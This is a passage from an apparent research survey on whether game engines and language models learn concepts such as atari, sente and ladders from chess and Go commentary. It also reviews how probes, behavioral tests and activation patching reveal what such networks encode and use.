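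More recently, researchers have studied this in language models that act as agents, for instance by using websites or fixing software. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from expert demonstrations and let the model try other actions at each step. If the expert booked a flight, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The model then wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trained on both the explanation and the action. These explanations can describe outcomes that the expert avoided and the demonstration doesn't show, based on what happened when the model tried the alternatives. The method outperformed plain imitation in all eight environments they tested. This does not settle the objection, because the model also trained on the expert's actions.

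In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, try to fix software, look at the available feedback and write an account of what had gone right or wrong. They then trained the model to predict only the words of that account, not the actions it had taken. The trained model attempted new problems without access to its earlier accounts. On a benchmark of 500 problems, its success rate rose from 44.2 to 49.2 percent, or 25 more problems. When the model was told to explain how it could have solved a problem more directly, its later attempts became about 12 percent shorter.

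This is the clearest evidence that learning to explain can change what a model does. The transfer may be easier here than in a game-playing network, because a language model produces explanations and actions through the same output, and the explanations often discuss which action would have been right. Light and colleagues also report progress on problems that the model had failed in all 64 initial attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 1.75 percent of attempts. A model with that success rate from the start would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so this is weaker evidence of progress than it seems.

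The benefit can also remain when the agent stops producing explanations. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that robots trained on written reasoning kept their improved performance when they acted without writing any.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) examined whether explanations can follow a change in behavior, the reverse of the effect Light and colleagues found. A language model learned to explain its own answers to one set of questions and, during the same training, learned new behavior on nonsense questions without any explanations for them. It correctly explained its behavior on 90.5 percent of the nonsense questions from training and 79.8 percent of new ones. So explanations can follow a change in behavior, but neither study guarantees that the two will match for a particular concept. A Go program that has learned to predict the words "the ladder works"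 would still need to be tested on whether it abandons the stone at D4 on an open board and runs when there is a white stone at K10.

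## Learning from chess and Go commentary

Researchers or their software produced most of the explanations in those experiments. Chess and Go players have been explaining their games to one another for far longer, in books, magazines and now on websites. Commentators annotate some of the moves in a game, and many of their notes describe threats that the opponent parried or moves that nobody played, so commentary may supply some of what game records lack.

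### What a comment adds to the record

Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, collected comments from GameKnot, a chess website whose members annotate their own games. In one example from the paper's appendix, a player with Black considers how White might answer Black's sixteenth move. If White's rook takes on c3, the player writes, Black's queen takes back. If White defends by moving a bishop to d2, Black's knight goes to e4. White's rook then takes on c3, the knight takes on g3, the rook takes on c6 and the knight takes on h1, which by the player's count wins a rook for Black.

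The game record contains only Black's move and White's actual reply. The comment adds the threat that was the reason for Black's move, a variation showing how the threat would work, and a verdict on the result. If White saw the danger and avoided it, the loss of the rook appears only in the comment.

Another comment in the appendix ranks White's tenth move below two alternatives. The writer considers a bishop move best and castling queenside second best, and also warns of a nasty reply, Black's bishop to g4. The comment contradicts the demonstration, because behavioral cloning would train a network to prefer the played move to the two better ones.

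A variation can show in full an outcome that the players avoided, and a commentator who states a reason for a move can distinguish two features that always occur together. Commentary is less likely to help with a condition that never arose in the games, because commentators mostly write about the position on the board.

### Collections of annotated games

Jhamtani and colleagues gathered 298,008 pairs of moves and comments from 11,578 games. They sorted the sentences into six categories.

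| Category | What the sentence is about | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the move does, such as attacking the queen | 31.4% |
| Quality | How good or bad the move is | 8.0% |
| Comparison | How the move compares with others | 3.7% |
| Planning or reason | Why the player chose it and what should follow | 31.2% |
| Context | Who is winning, and the state of the game | 12.6% |
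| General | The players, the tournament, proverbs and jokes | 29.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a sentence can belong to several categories. They are also rough, because a classifier trained on hand-labeled comments assigned most of the labels, and it was right about planning only 65 percent of the time.

Sentences about comparisons and plans are the most likely to discuss moves that nobody played. But Jhamtani and colleagues, who wanted to train programs to write commentary, used only descriptions, verdicts and comparisons because they considered the other three categories, including plans, too varied to learn. In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) later collected 373,919 triplets of position, move and comment from the same website, and they also concentrated on descriptions,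 verdicts and comparisons.

The largest Go collection here comes from the Go Teaching Ladder, which ran from 1994 to 2016 and let players submit games for a volunteer to review. A reviewer had to have a higher rating than the player who asked for the review, whereas on GameKnot the commentator is often one of the two players. Tomlin and colleagues collected 9,524 of the ladder's full-size board games, with 458,182 comments, or about 48 per game. Half of the comments have 14 words or fewer.

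Many reviewers also added variations, but Tomlin and colleagues left these out. The comments were enough for their purpose, which was to find out which concepts a network represents in the positions that occurred. But a reviewer would use a variation to play out a ladder and show a student why it fails. In all three projects, researchers left out much of the material that goes beyond the game record.

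### What commentators leave out

Tomlin and colleagues point out that reviewers often don't mention an atari or eyes (the surrounded empty points that keep a group alive) because everyone involved can see them. The absence of the word therefore tells a learner very little about whether the feature is present. If reviewers mention only one atari in five, for example, a network trained to predict the word learns when reviewers find an atari worth mentioning rather than when there is one.

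The position doesn't determine the subject of a comment either. Jhamtani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a player would describe the move, judge it or compare it with others. Its inputs were the board, the threats on it and an evaluation from a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and finds good moves. The classifier was right 33.4 percent of the time, about what guessing among three categories would achieve.

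Reviewers also mention things that did not occur in the game. Tomlin and colleagues treat this as noise, which makes sense if the aim is to match words to the stones on the board. For a learner that lacks a concept, though, these mentions can be the most useful part of the comment. When a reviewer writes that White can't run because of the ladder, the ladder will probably never be played out. It is hard for a program to tell whether "ladder" refers to the position, a variation or a mistake the player was right to avoid.

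Many comments also seem wrong when read next to a single move. Jhamtani and colleagues showed annotators a move and a comment describing it, and the annotators judged about 30 percent of the human comments incorrect. They could tell from the comment which move the player had made in fewer than half of the cases. Part of the reason is that comments often refer to other parts of the game, which the annotators did not see. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024), five fairly strong players rated human comments on 50 moves from the same website, and the comments scored 0.62 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

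### Why commentary programs need engines

Most of the work with these collections has been on programs that write commentary rather than programs that learn to play from it. The mistakes the commentary-writing programs make still give an idea of how much a program can learn about chess from text.

Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, observed that professional commentators are usually players themselves, and that experts analyze games more thoroughly than amateurs. They therefore gave their program a neural network that could play chess. The network learned from self-play and from 36 million moves by players rated above 2,000, and it shared its representation of the board with the part of the program that wrote the text. The program played out the moves it predicted before writing about a plan, and it compared a move with the best alternative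 its engine could find.

Zang and colleagues built one version with a weaker engine and one with a stronger engine. In 100 games against the weaker engine, the stronger one won 44, drew 55 and lost one. Human judges rated the stronger version's comments 3.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.30 for the weaker version's and 3.84 for comments by people. The difference between the two versions is small, but in the direction Zang and colleagues expected.

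Lee and colleagues more completely separated chess knowledge from writing. During training, they extracted the writer's verdict and any suggested moves from each comment and gave these to a language model along with the position. The model learned to write text that agreed with the verdict and suggestions. When it had to comment on a new move, a strong engine called Leela supplied the verdict and the best move instead, so the model could write about moves that the GameKnot members would not have found.

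A learner, too, would have to extract the suggested moves to benefit from rejected alternatives. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to do this using several hundred hand-labeled comments, and in a test its output was correct about two thirds of the time.

In blind comparisons, crowdworkers preferred the full system's comments to those of Jhamtani and colleagues' program in 72 to 75 percent of samples, but to those of a model that had the position and no help from the engine in only 54 to 59 percent. A third competitor received neither the position nor the move and just produced text that sounded like chess commentary. Workers preferred the full system to it in 55 percent of samples for descriptions, 65 percent for verdicts and 67 percent for comparisons. With 100 samples in each comparison, the results near 55 percent could be due to chance. The workers had to find checkmating moves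 before taking part, so they knew some chess, but plausible wording was evidently enough to satisfy such readers much of the time.

By 2024 a general language model could write fluent commentary without special training. Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o under three conditions, which were the model alone, the model with an engine's evaluation of the move, and the model with both the evaluation and a list of the chess concepts that the move affected most. To make the list, they trained simple classifiers to detect 21 concepts, such as king safety or passed pawns, in the internal activations of Leela's network. They then compared each concept's score before and after the move.

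| | GPT-4o alone | With engine evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Error rate: illegal moves or missing pieces | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Error rate: immediate tactics | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Error rate: long-term advantages | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Error rate: overall judgment | 32% | 30% | 34% |

Players rated GPT-4o's comments as more fluent than those by people (0.84 compared with 0.62), but much less often correct. The model had learned to write like a chess commentator without learning to identify reliably where the pieces were. Giving it the engine's evaluation, a single number, helped little. Telling it what had changed on the board helped more, though mainly with simple errors. Kim and colleagues also listed the existing attacks in their prompt to stop the model from inventing pieces, so the concepts may not account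 for all of the improvement.

The same study also tested whether models could find the winning move in positions with a checkmate in one move. GPT-4o found it in 56 percent of positions, and in 74 percent when the prompt mentioned that there was such a checkmate without giving the move. Here, naming a concept helped the model choose the right action, at least when it already had some ability. A smaller version of GPT-4o improved only from 1.4 to 3.1 percent.

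### Learning to play from comments

In *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy (2019) used commentary to teach a program which moves are good. They trained one classifier to find comments about move quality and another to decide whether those comments were favorable. Ordinary software for judging the tone of a text fails here because a phrase like "an attack on the queen" sounds negative but usually describes a good move. The classifiers turned a collection of about 300,000 comments, extended with material from six other websites, into roughly 15,000 moves labeled good or bad. A neural network learned to predict these labels from the board before and after the move, and the program played the move the network rated highest.

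SentiMATE won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. SentiMATE was too weak to force checkmate, so Kamlish and colleagues stopped each game after 40 moves and used an engine to determine who was ahead. It also won both of its games against a version of the program DeepChess that looked only one move ahead. SentiMATE had therefore learned something from the comments, but not much, since even a beginner should nearly always beat random moves. The method also keeps only a comment's verdict on a move and discards the reason. If a player writes that a move is bad because it loses a rook in three moves, the network receives only the label "bad".

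Textbooks discuss more moves that nobody played, but this makes the labels harder to assign. One sentence may mention several moves by both sides, and a program has to decide which the author's judgment applies to. *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (2023) describes an attempt to do this, again by classifying each judgment as favorable or unfavorable to the player.

*ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) avoided the need for labels by training a language model directly on text, including 17.5 million online games, 3.2 million puzzles, about 8,000 chess books, 140,000 forum posts and 245,000 annotated games. Because chess moves can be written as text, the model learned to predict moves and comments in the same way. In a test of tracking the pieces through a short series of moves, it scored 99.5 percent, compared with 23.2 percent before this training.

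That improvement could have come entirely from the games. ChessGPT learned from games, puzzles and prose together, so comparing it with a model that learned from none of them can't isolate the effect of the prose. The mixture also didn't make ChessGPT a reliable player. It solved 11.8 percent of Kim and colleagues' checkmate problems, although the puzzles and books it learned from must have contained many checkmates.

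Feng and colleagues trained a second model, ChessCLIP, only on the 1.3 million pairs of positions and comments in the annotated games. It learned to judge how well a text fits a position and a move. Given a position and a written description, it can try every legal move and pick the one that fits the description best. This connects commentary to action more directly than SentiMATE does, because the description can contain a plan or a threat instead of only a verdict. But somebody still has to provide a description that applies to the position.

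The strongest of these players is LoGos, a language model that plays Go and writes out its reasoning. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained it on 100,000 human comments, general reasoning problems and more than ten million Go positions analyzed by KataGo. A fixed template turned KataGo's analysis into sentences. Each of these examples names several possible moves, gives the continuation KataGo expected after each, and ends with the best move and its estimated chance of winning. The paper then used reinforcement learning, letting LoGos reason freely about positions and rewarding it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for estimating their value accurately.

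On 1,000 test positions, the seven-billion-parameter version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.1 percent of the time. The best general language model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 34.3 percent, and a specialized network that imitates human beginners scored 67.4 percent. Ma and colleagues rate LoGos's play as professional level.

A language model can learn to play Go well from text that includes unplayed moves. But an engine wrote most of that text, with about a hundred analyzed positions for every human comment, and also provided the rewards. The human comments probably contributed more to LoGos's language about Go than to its playing strength. The template resembles a commentator's variations in form, but it shows only that one move leads to a better result than another, without giving the reason, such as a ladder or a weak group.

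### How much an engine's analysis loses as text

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) note that language models have trained on more chess literature than most experts will ever study, yet play far worse than engines. They measured how much a model gains when it can consult an engine, and whether it matters if the engine's answer arrives as text.

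The language model had 14 billion parameters and could query Leela about the current position or the position after a possible move. One version received a written list of Leela's top moves, with their probabilities and evaluations. Another received the same list plus 32 inputs that a small network computed from Leela's internal activations. A third had no engine. All three went through the same reinforcement learning.

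| What the language model received | Human moves predicted | Correlation with puzzle difficulty | Correlation with puzzle interest | Commentary score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 34% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Engine's output as text | 45% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Text and internal activations | 53% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Text from the engine helped on most tasks, but activations helped more on all of them. The difference was greatest in predicting which puzzles people find interesting, where the written list didn't help. When S I and colleagues shuffled the 32 inputs, performance fell toward that of the text version, so the advantage came from the information in the inputs, not from the extra room for computation.

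A language model scored the commentary, but skilled human players agreed with the ranking, preferring the version with activations in 72 percent of 180 judgments. They saw a larger difference in strategic insight than in accuracy. The version with activations also made more use of unplayed moves. In 40 percent of its commentary sessions, its main method was to try a hypothetical move, query the engine about the result and compare the two positions. The text version mostly adopted the engine's first choice, whatever the task.

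This is evidence against relying on a short written summary of what an engine computes. It is weaker evidence about commentary in general, because a list of moves with numbers is much less informative than a good annotator's notes, which might well explain why a puzzle is interesting.

### A test of atari and sente

In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested whether a model trained on commentary could use a particular concept when the position required it, which none of the studies above did. Their model was a version of LoGos that they had trained further on comments from the Go Teaching Ladder.

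A move is *sente* if the opponent has to answer it nearby or suffer a serious loss, so the player who made it keeps the initiative. An atari is often sente because it threatens a capture, but a player also needs to know whether the threat matters. If the threatened stones are worth little, the opponent can let them go and play somewhere more valuable.

Chen and colleagues prepared 9,398 training examples, each with the moves so far, the current board, a candidate move and a reviewer's comment on that move. They labeled each example with a Go term and KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning after the move. A program chose the term by matching patterns of stones, giving atari priority when several terms applied. Atari was the right term in 1,684 examples. LoGos learned to produce the term, the estimate and the comment.

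The main test used 1,000 contrast pairs built from professional games. On the original board, move A is an atari that the opponent must answer, and move B takes an important point elsewhere. Both are good, because the player can make the threat first and still get to B. On the changed board, one stone has been moved, which gives the threatened group another liberty, so A is no longer an atari. The opponent can ignore it and take the important point, so A is a serious mistake while B remains good.

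In the published example, move A threatens five white stones and would rescue four black ones. Moving one black stone reduces Black's chance of winning after A from about even to about 3 percent. Across all 1,000 pairs, KataGo's average estimate of the chance of winning after A was 48.0 percent on the original board and 4.6 percent on the changed one.

LoGos labeled A as follows:

| Label on the original board | Label on the changed board | Share of pairs |
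|---|---|---|
| Atari | Atari | 58.1% |
| Atari | Not atari (both correct) | 14.6% |
| Not atari | Atari | 1.5% |
| Not atari | Not atari | 25.8% |

Tossing a coin for each board would get both labels right in 25 percent of pairs. LoGos did worse because it usually gave the same answer twice. It seems to have relied mainly on features that the two boards share, such as a group that looks short of liberties. The moved stone had some influence, since the label changed in 161 pairs and 146 of those changes were in the right direction. LoGos was good at recognizing moves that were nowhere near an atari, and labeled B correctly on both boards in 91.8 percent of pairs.

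LoGos identified atari less often in larger groups. When A put a single group in atari, LoGos identified it in 69.8 percent of cases if the group had two stones and in 58.0 percent if it had five or more. Counting a group's liberties requires looking around the whole group, so this pattern fits a model that relies on the stones near the move.

Chen and colleagues also tested 500 separate positions in which A is an atari but the opponent gains more by ignoring it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning averaged 3.8 percent after A and 47.9 percent after a better move. LoGos identified the atari in 59.0 percent of these positions.

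LoGos's judgment of the moves was hard to measure because it often gave every move in a position a chance of winning close to 0 or close to 100 percent. Nearly half of its training labels had been that extreme. Chen and colleagues therefore counted a preference only if LoGos put one move above 50 percent and the other below. On the original boards, it preferred A to a third, very bad move in 97.2 percent of the cases that counted, so it could usually tell a good move from an obviously terrible one.

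Comparing A with B on the changed boards was a different matter. Only 87 pairs counted, and LoGos wrongly preferred A in 70 of them. In the positions with a real but poor atari, it preferred A in 24 of the 45 cases that counted. Its preferences were closely related to the term it had given the move:

| Position | Preferred A when it labeled A atari | Preferred A when it gave another label |
|---|---|---|
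| Original board: A is a good atari | 96.0% | 40.9% |
| Changed board: A is bad and not an atari | 90.8% | 50.0% |
| Separate positions: A is an atari but bad | 73.1% | 26.3% |

LoGos therefore tended to favor moves that it labeled atari even when they were bad. On the changed boards, the label was wrong. In the separate positions, LoGos labeled the atari correctly but still favored the wrong move in 19 of 26 cases. A rule such as "atari moves are good" would explain this and could predict many moves correctly in ordinary games. But the label may not have caused the preference. A group that appears short of liberties could lead LoGos both to write "atari" and to rate the move highly. Chen and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

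They also had no comparison model trained without the commentary. The original LoGos might have done better or worse on the same pairs, so the results don't show whether the reviewers' comments helped. Researchers could test this by training two copies of LoGos on the same positions and winning chances, including comments and terms for only one, and testing both on the contrast pairs.

The added terms may have caused some of the errors. The program that assigned them checked patterns of stones around the move, but a large group can have liberties far from the move. If the patterns missed those liberties, some of the training labels were wrong in the same way as LoGos's answers. The training data also contained no deliberate contrast pairs, which would have penalized a model for judging only by the general look of the group.

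Finally, Chen and colleagues examined only LoGos's written output. A network's activations can contain information that does not affect its answers, so LoGos may have represented the liberties more accurately than its labels suggest.

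## Finding concepts inside game engines

A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a network's internal activations, could help determine whether LoGos represents liberties more accurately than its labels suggest. Researchers have used probes on chess, Go and Hex engines. Most of these engines produce no words, so their moves and activations are the only evidence of what they have learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing flourished in language research between 2016 and 2019. They caution that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

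### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Go network encodes the concept "this ladder works". The researcher collects positions in which a ladder could start and labels each one 1 if the ladder works and 0 if it fails. The network then processes each position with its parameters fixed, and the researcher records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers $h$. From these the probe computes

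$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $w$ contains one weight per activation and $b$ is a constant. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the probe's estimate of the probability that the ladder works. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$.

Suppose a probe uses two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and $b$ is −0.5. A position with activations 1.5 and 0.5 gives $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, so the probe predicts that the ladder works. A position with activations 0.2 and 0.9 gives $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27. The researcher scores the probe on labeled positions held out from training, and usually repeats the procedure for every layer.

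A probe can also score well because it has enough parameters to learn the task on its own. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. Hewitt and Liang call this difference of 26 points the probe's *selectivity*. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy reveals much less about ELMo.

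*Selectivity* depends on the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word like "love" the same part of speech every time, though it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. This makes the control a memory exercise that doesn't resemble language. The paper proposes a different comparison, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that later work found the two methods almost equivalent.

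A Go position already determines whether a ladder works, so a network can only make this information easier to read. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, therefore compare each probe with one that reads the raw board. If the probe does much better on a later layer, the network has computed part of the concept, or of something closely correlated with it.

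A high probe score does not show that the network uses the concept. Researchers train the probe after the network has finished learning, and the probe does not affect the network's output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value for some property, so the property could not help the network with its task, yet probes could still learn to read it from the activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) likewise concludes that probes can extract a property with high accuracy even if the task doesn't require it. A probe might therefore find a concept whose condition never arises in demonstrations, even though the concept never helped the network with its task.

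A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may either lack the concept or encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used probes to find out which human chess concepts AlphaZero had learned, when in training it learned them, and in which layers they appeared. AlphaZero learned from self-play, so it could not have picked up these concepts by copying people.

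The labels came from software. Some were parts of the chess engine Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as king safety and mobility, and another 116 were features that McGrath and colleagues programmed themselves, such as forks and pins. They took the positions from 100,000 human games. For numerical concepts, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept.

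The network had 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept, layer and saved stage of training, and penalized large weights so that each probe would rely on few activations. They scored probes for numerical concepts by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board and others to predict random values.

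Probes could read many concepts more easily after about 32,000 of the million training steps. They could barely predict Stockfish's overall score at first, and their predictions began to improve substantially only after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, they predicted the score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. A second training run gave similar results.

One of the concepts was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Players avoid the checkmate itself, but the threatening position appears in human games. Probes detected this concept with high accuracy, and their accuracy rose throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself, and not only the search, calculates at least one move ahead. This plausibly results from training the network to match the search, which examines the opponent's replies.

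Other concepts, including Stockfish's measures of threats and of the balance of pieces, were easiest to detect in an early layer and became harder to detect in later ones. The network may have used them as intermediate results and then discarded them, or later layers may have encoded them in a way that linear probes can't detect. A researcher who probed only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network had never computed them.

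McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probes' predictions of Stockfish's score were furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such a capture, because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. Accounting for it is more useful in AlphaZero's network, since AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange. These errors seem to occur because the network's concept differs from the label, rather than because the network failed to learn a concept.

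McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have detected a correlated feature instead of the concept itself. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the feature and the concept are also correlated in those positions. The probe faces the same difficulty as any learner trained on examples where a concept is confounded with another feature.

### Reading Go comments from a network

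Tomlin and colleagues took their labels from people instead of an engine. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether a reviewer on the Go Teaching Ladder had used a particular word when commenting on the position. They probed two networks: one trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games, and ELF OpenGo, which was trained through self-play.

They scored each probe by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

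| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | Toward the center | 0.56 | 0.58 |

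The low score for atari doesn't mean that the networks failed to represent it, since reviewers often don't mention an atari that everyone can see. Tomlin and colleagues also used simple rules to label four patterns directly on the board. The average scores for these patterns were 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the 30 Go terms. The patterns were easiest to read from early layers, and the terms from later ones.

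They also tested 60 control words with no special meaning in Go. Most were harder to predict than the Go terms, but "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms. Presumably reviewers use this word more often in certain kinds of positions. A probe can predict the word even if the networks have no concept corresponding to it.

Ladders were the hardest of these patterns to decode. Tomlin and colleagues labeled a point as a ladder move if it was the only liberty of a player's group and playing there would give the group exactly two liberties. They did not look for the finished staircase, which players seldom produce. By their rule, E4 is a ladder move in the example with the white stone at D4, whether or not White has another stone at K10. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a network encodes whether the ladder works. Ju and colleagues tested that more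 directly with a ladder head that had to predict whether the group would escape.

The two networks also received different inputs, which complicates the comparison. The imitation network's input included each group's number of liberties, which should have made the ladder label easier to compute, so its lower score for ladders is somewhat surprising.

### Probes and behavioral tests in Hex

None of these probes tested what the network would do with a concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, therefore combined probes with *behavioral tests*, situations where an agent acts correctly only if it can use the concept. They studied an AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board. Two players take turns placing stones in six-sided cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and White the left and right. Stones never leave the board,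 and the game can't end in a draw.

An important concept is the *bridge*, two stones of one color that share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other and connects the stones. Lovering and colleagues tested seven such positive concepts and two negative ones, which concern cells that are pointless to fill. A *dead cell* can't affect the result, no matter which player fills it. A *captured cell* effectively belongs to one player, because that player can respond to any opposing stone placed there by making it useless.

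For each concept, they generated about 2,500 boards to train and test the probes. To make a board with a bridge, they placed the pattern somewhere on the board and added random enemy stones. Boards without the bridge had the same numbers of stones, but the bridge's stones were scattered. For the control, they shuffled the cells of every board using the same random rearrangement. The shuffled boards contain the same information as the originals, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. A concept's selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the original boards minus its accuracy on the shuffled boards.

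The behavioral tests used 100 boards per concept. In tests of positive concepts, Lovering and colleagues connected the pattern to the agent's edges and gave the opponent a chain that would win if the agent responded incorrectly. With a bridge, the opponent fills one of the two shared cells, and the agent has to fill the other or lose.

By the end of training, the program could use all the positive concepts to win. It improved on these tests about halfway through training, and it passed them earlier when it used search than when the policy network alone chose the moves. Its behavior also began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search found the concepts first and the network learned them as it was trained to match the search. This order is plausible for a bridge, because a program can find the correct reply by trying the possible moves, even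 if its network does not yet encode the pattern.

An agent can pass a behavioral test without encoding the concept in its network, or by using a different concept. Lovering and colleagues point out that a rule such as "interrupt a chain that is about to win" would be enough to pass all their tests of positive concepts. They argue that the agent still had to find the particular move each pattern required, and that its results differed somewhat between concepts.

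The negative concepts were harder to read from the network, and the program did not use them fully. To test its use of them, Lovering and colleagues had the program play both sides to the end of the game and checked whether it filled a dead or captured cell. It still did so in about 25 percent of tests at the end of training.

The program may have learned the dead-cell concept and still fail these tests, because it gets the same reward for winning slowly as for winning quickly. Once it is certain to win, a wasted move doesn't reduce its reward. In one such position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A wrong move lost the game in the tests of positive concepts, but not in the dead-cell tests. In the terms used earlier, these positions were often not decisive, which would also explain why training did little to teach the network the concept. A fairer test would use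 close games in which a wasted move loses.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses what it encodes by changing its activations and seeing whether the output changes. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) did this for ladders in Leela Zero, a 40-layer, open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. Like AlphaGo Zero, it receives no computed ladder information. Du examined the network without search.

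The experiment used 50 pairs of boards on which a ladder had started and Black, the attacker, was to move. Only one board in each pair had a ladder breaker. Leela Zero gave the ladder move an average probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one. (Du averaged the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which gave −0.925 and −3.375.) The breaker therefore affected the probability the network gave the move, but this result alone doesn't show how.

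Du used a method called *activation patching*. The network first processes the board with the breaker, and the researcher saves its activations. It then processes the board without the breaker, but at one chosen place the researcher replaces its activations with the saved ones. If that part of the network carries the information about the breaker, the probability of the ladder move should fall even though there is no breaker on the board. The size of the effect is

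$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}},$$

where each $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the network acted as though the breaker were there.

Each layer of Leela Zero has 256 *channels*, grids with one number for each point on the board. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers, which changes just 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9 percent. By the formula, that lowers the average probability of the ladder move from 39.7 percent to about 5.6 percent. The next largest effect of any channel was 15.7 percent.

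Other channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder when Du plotted their activations, but they had no causal role in the decision. A researcher relying on these plots, or perhaps on a probe, could have concluded that Leela Zero plays out ladders move by move. Du thinks it uses simple heuristics instead, because the information about the breaker is already in channel 118 by the fifth layer.

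Channel 118 doesn't encode the whole concept of a ladder either. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel seems to respond to a stone where a breaker would be, while other parts of the network determine whether a ladder has started. Pairs such as the earlier one with white stones at M12 and M15 would help show how precisely the channel follows the ladder's path.

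The result also applies to only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run. Leela Zero has to learn each direction separately, and two of Du's collaborators found similar channels for the others. Information can travel at most two lines per layer in this network, so five layers cover only about ten lines. Breakers farther away would have to affect the move through later layers. Du could not fully explain how channel 118 forms. The 154 layer-channel combinations that seemed important for forming it reproduced only about 40 percent of its effect.

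### Encoded, used and stated

A concept is *encoded* if a probe can read it from the network's activations, and *used* if changing it in the activations changes what the network does. It is *available to be stated* if the system can correctly apply a word for it. A system can have a concept in one of these ways and not in another.

Leela Zero uses information about ladder breakers but cannot describe it in words. LoGos could name an atari correctly and still favor the wrong move. In 116 of Chen and colleagues' contrast pairs, moving a stone shifted LoGos's estimate of the same move's chance of winning from one side of 50 percent to the other. In 103 of those pairs, the higher estimate was for the board where the move was a good atari. Chen and colleagues do not report whether LoGos also changed its label for the move in these pairs, so it is unclear how often the label and the estimate changed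 together.

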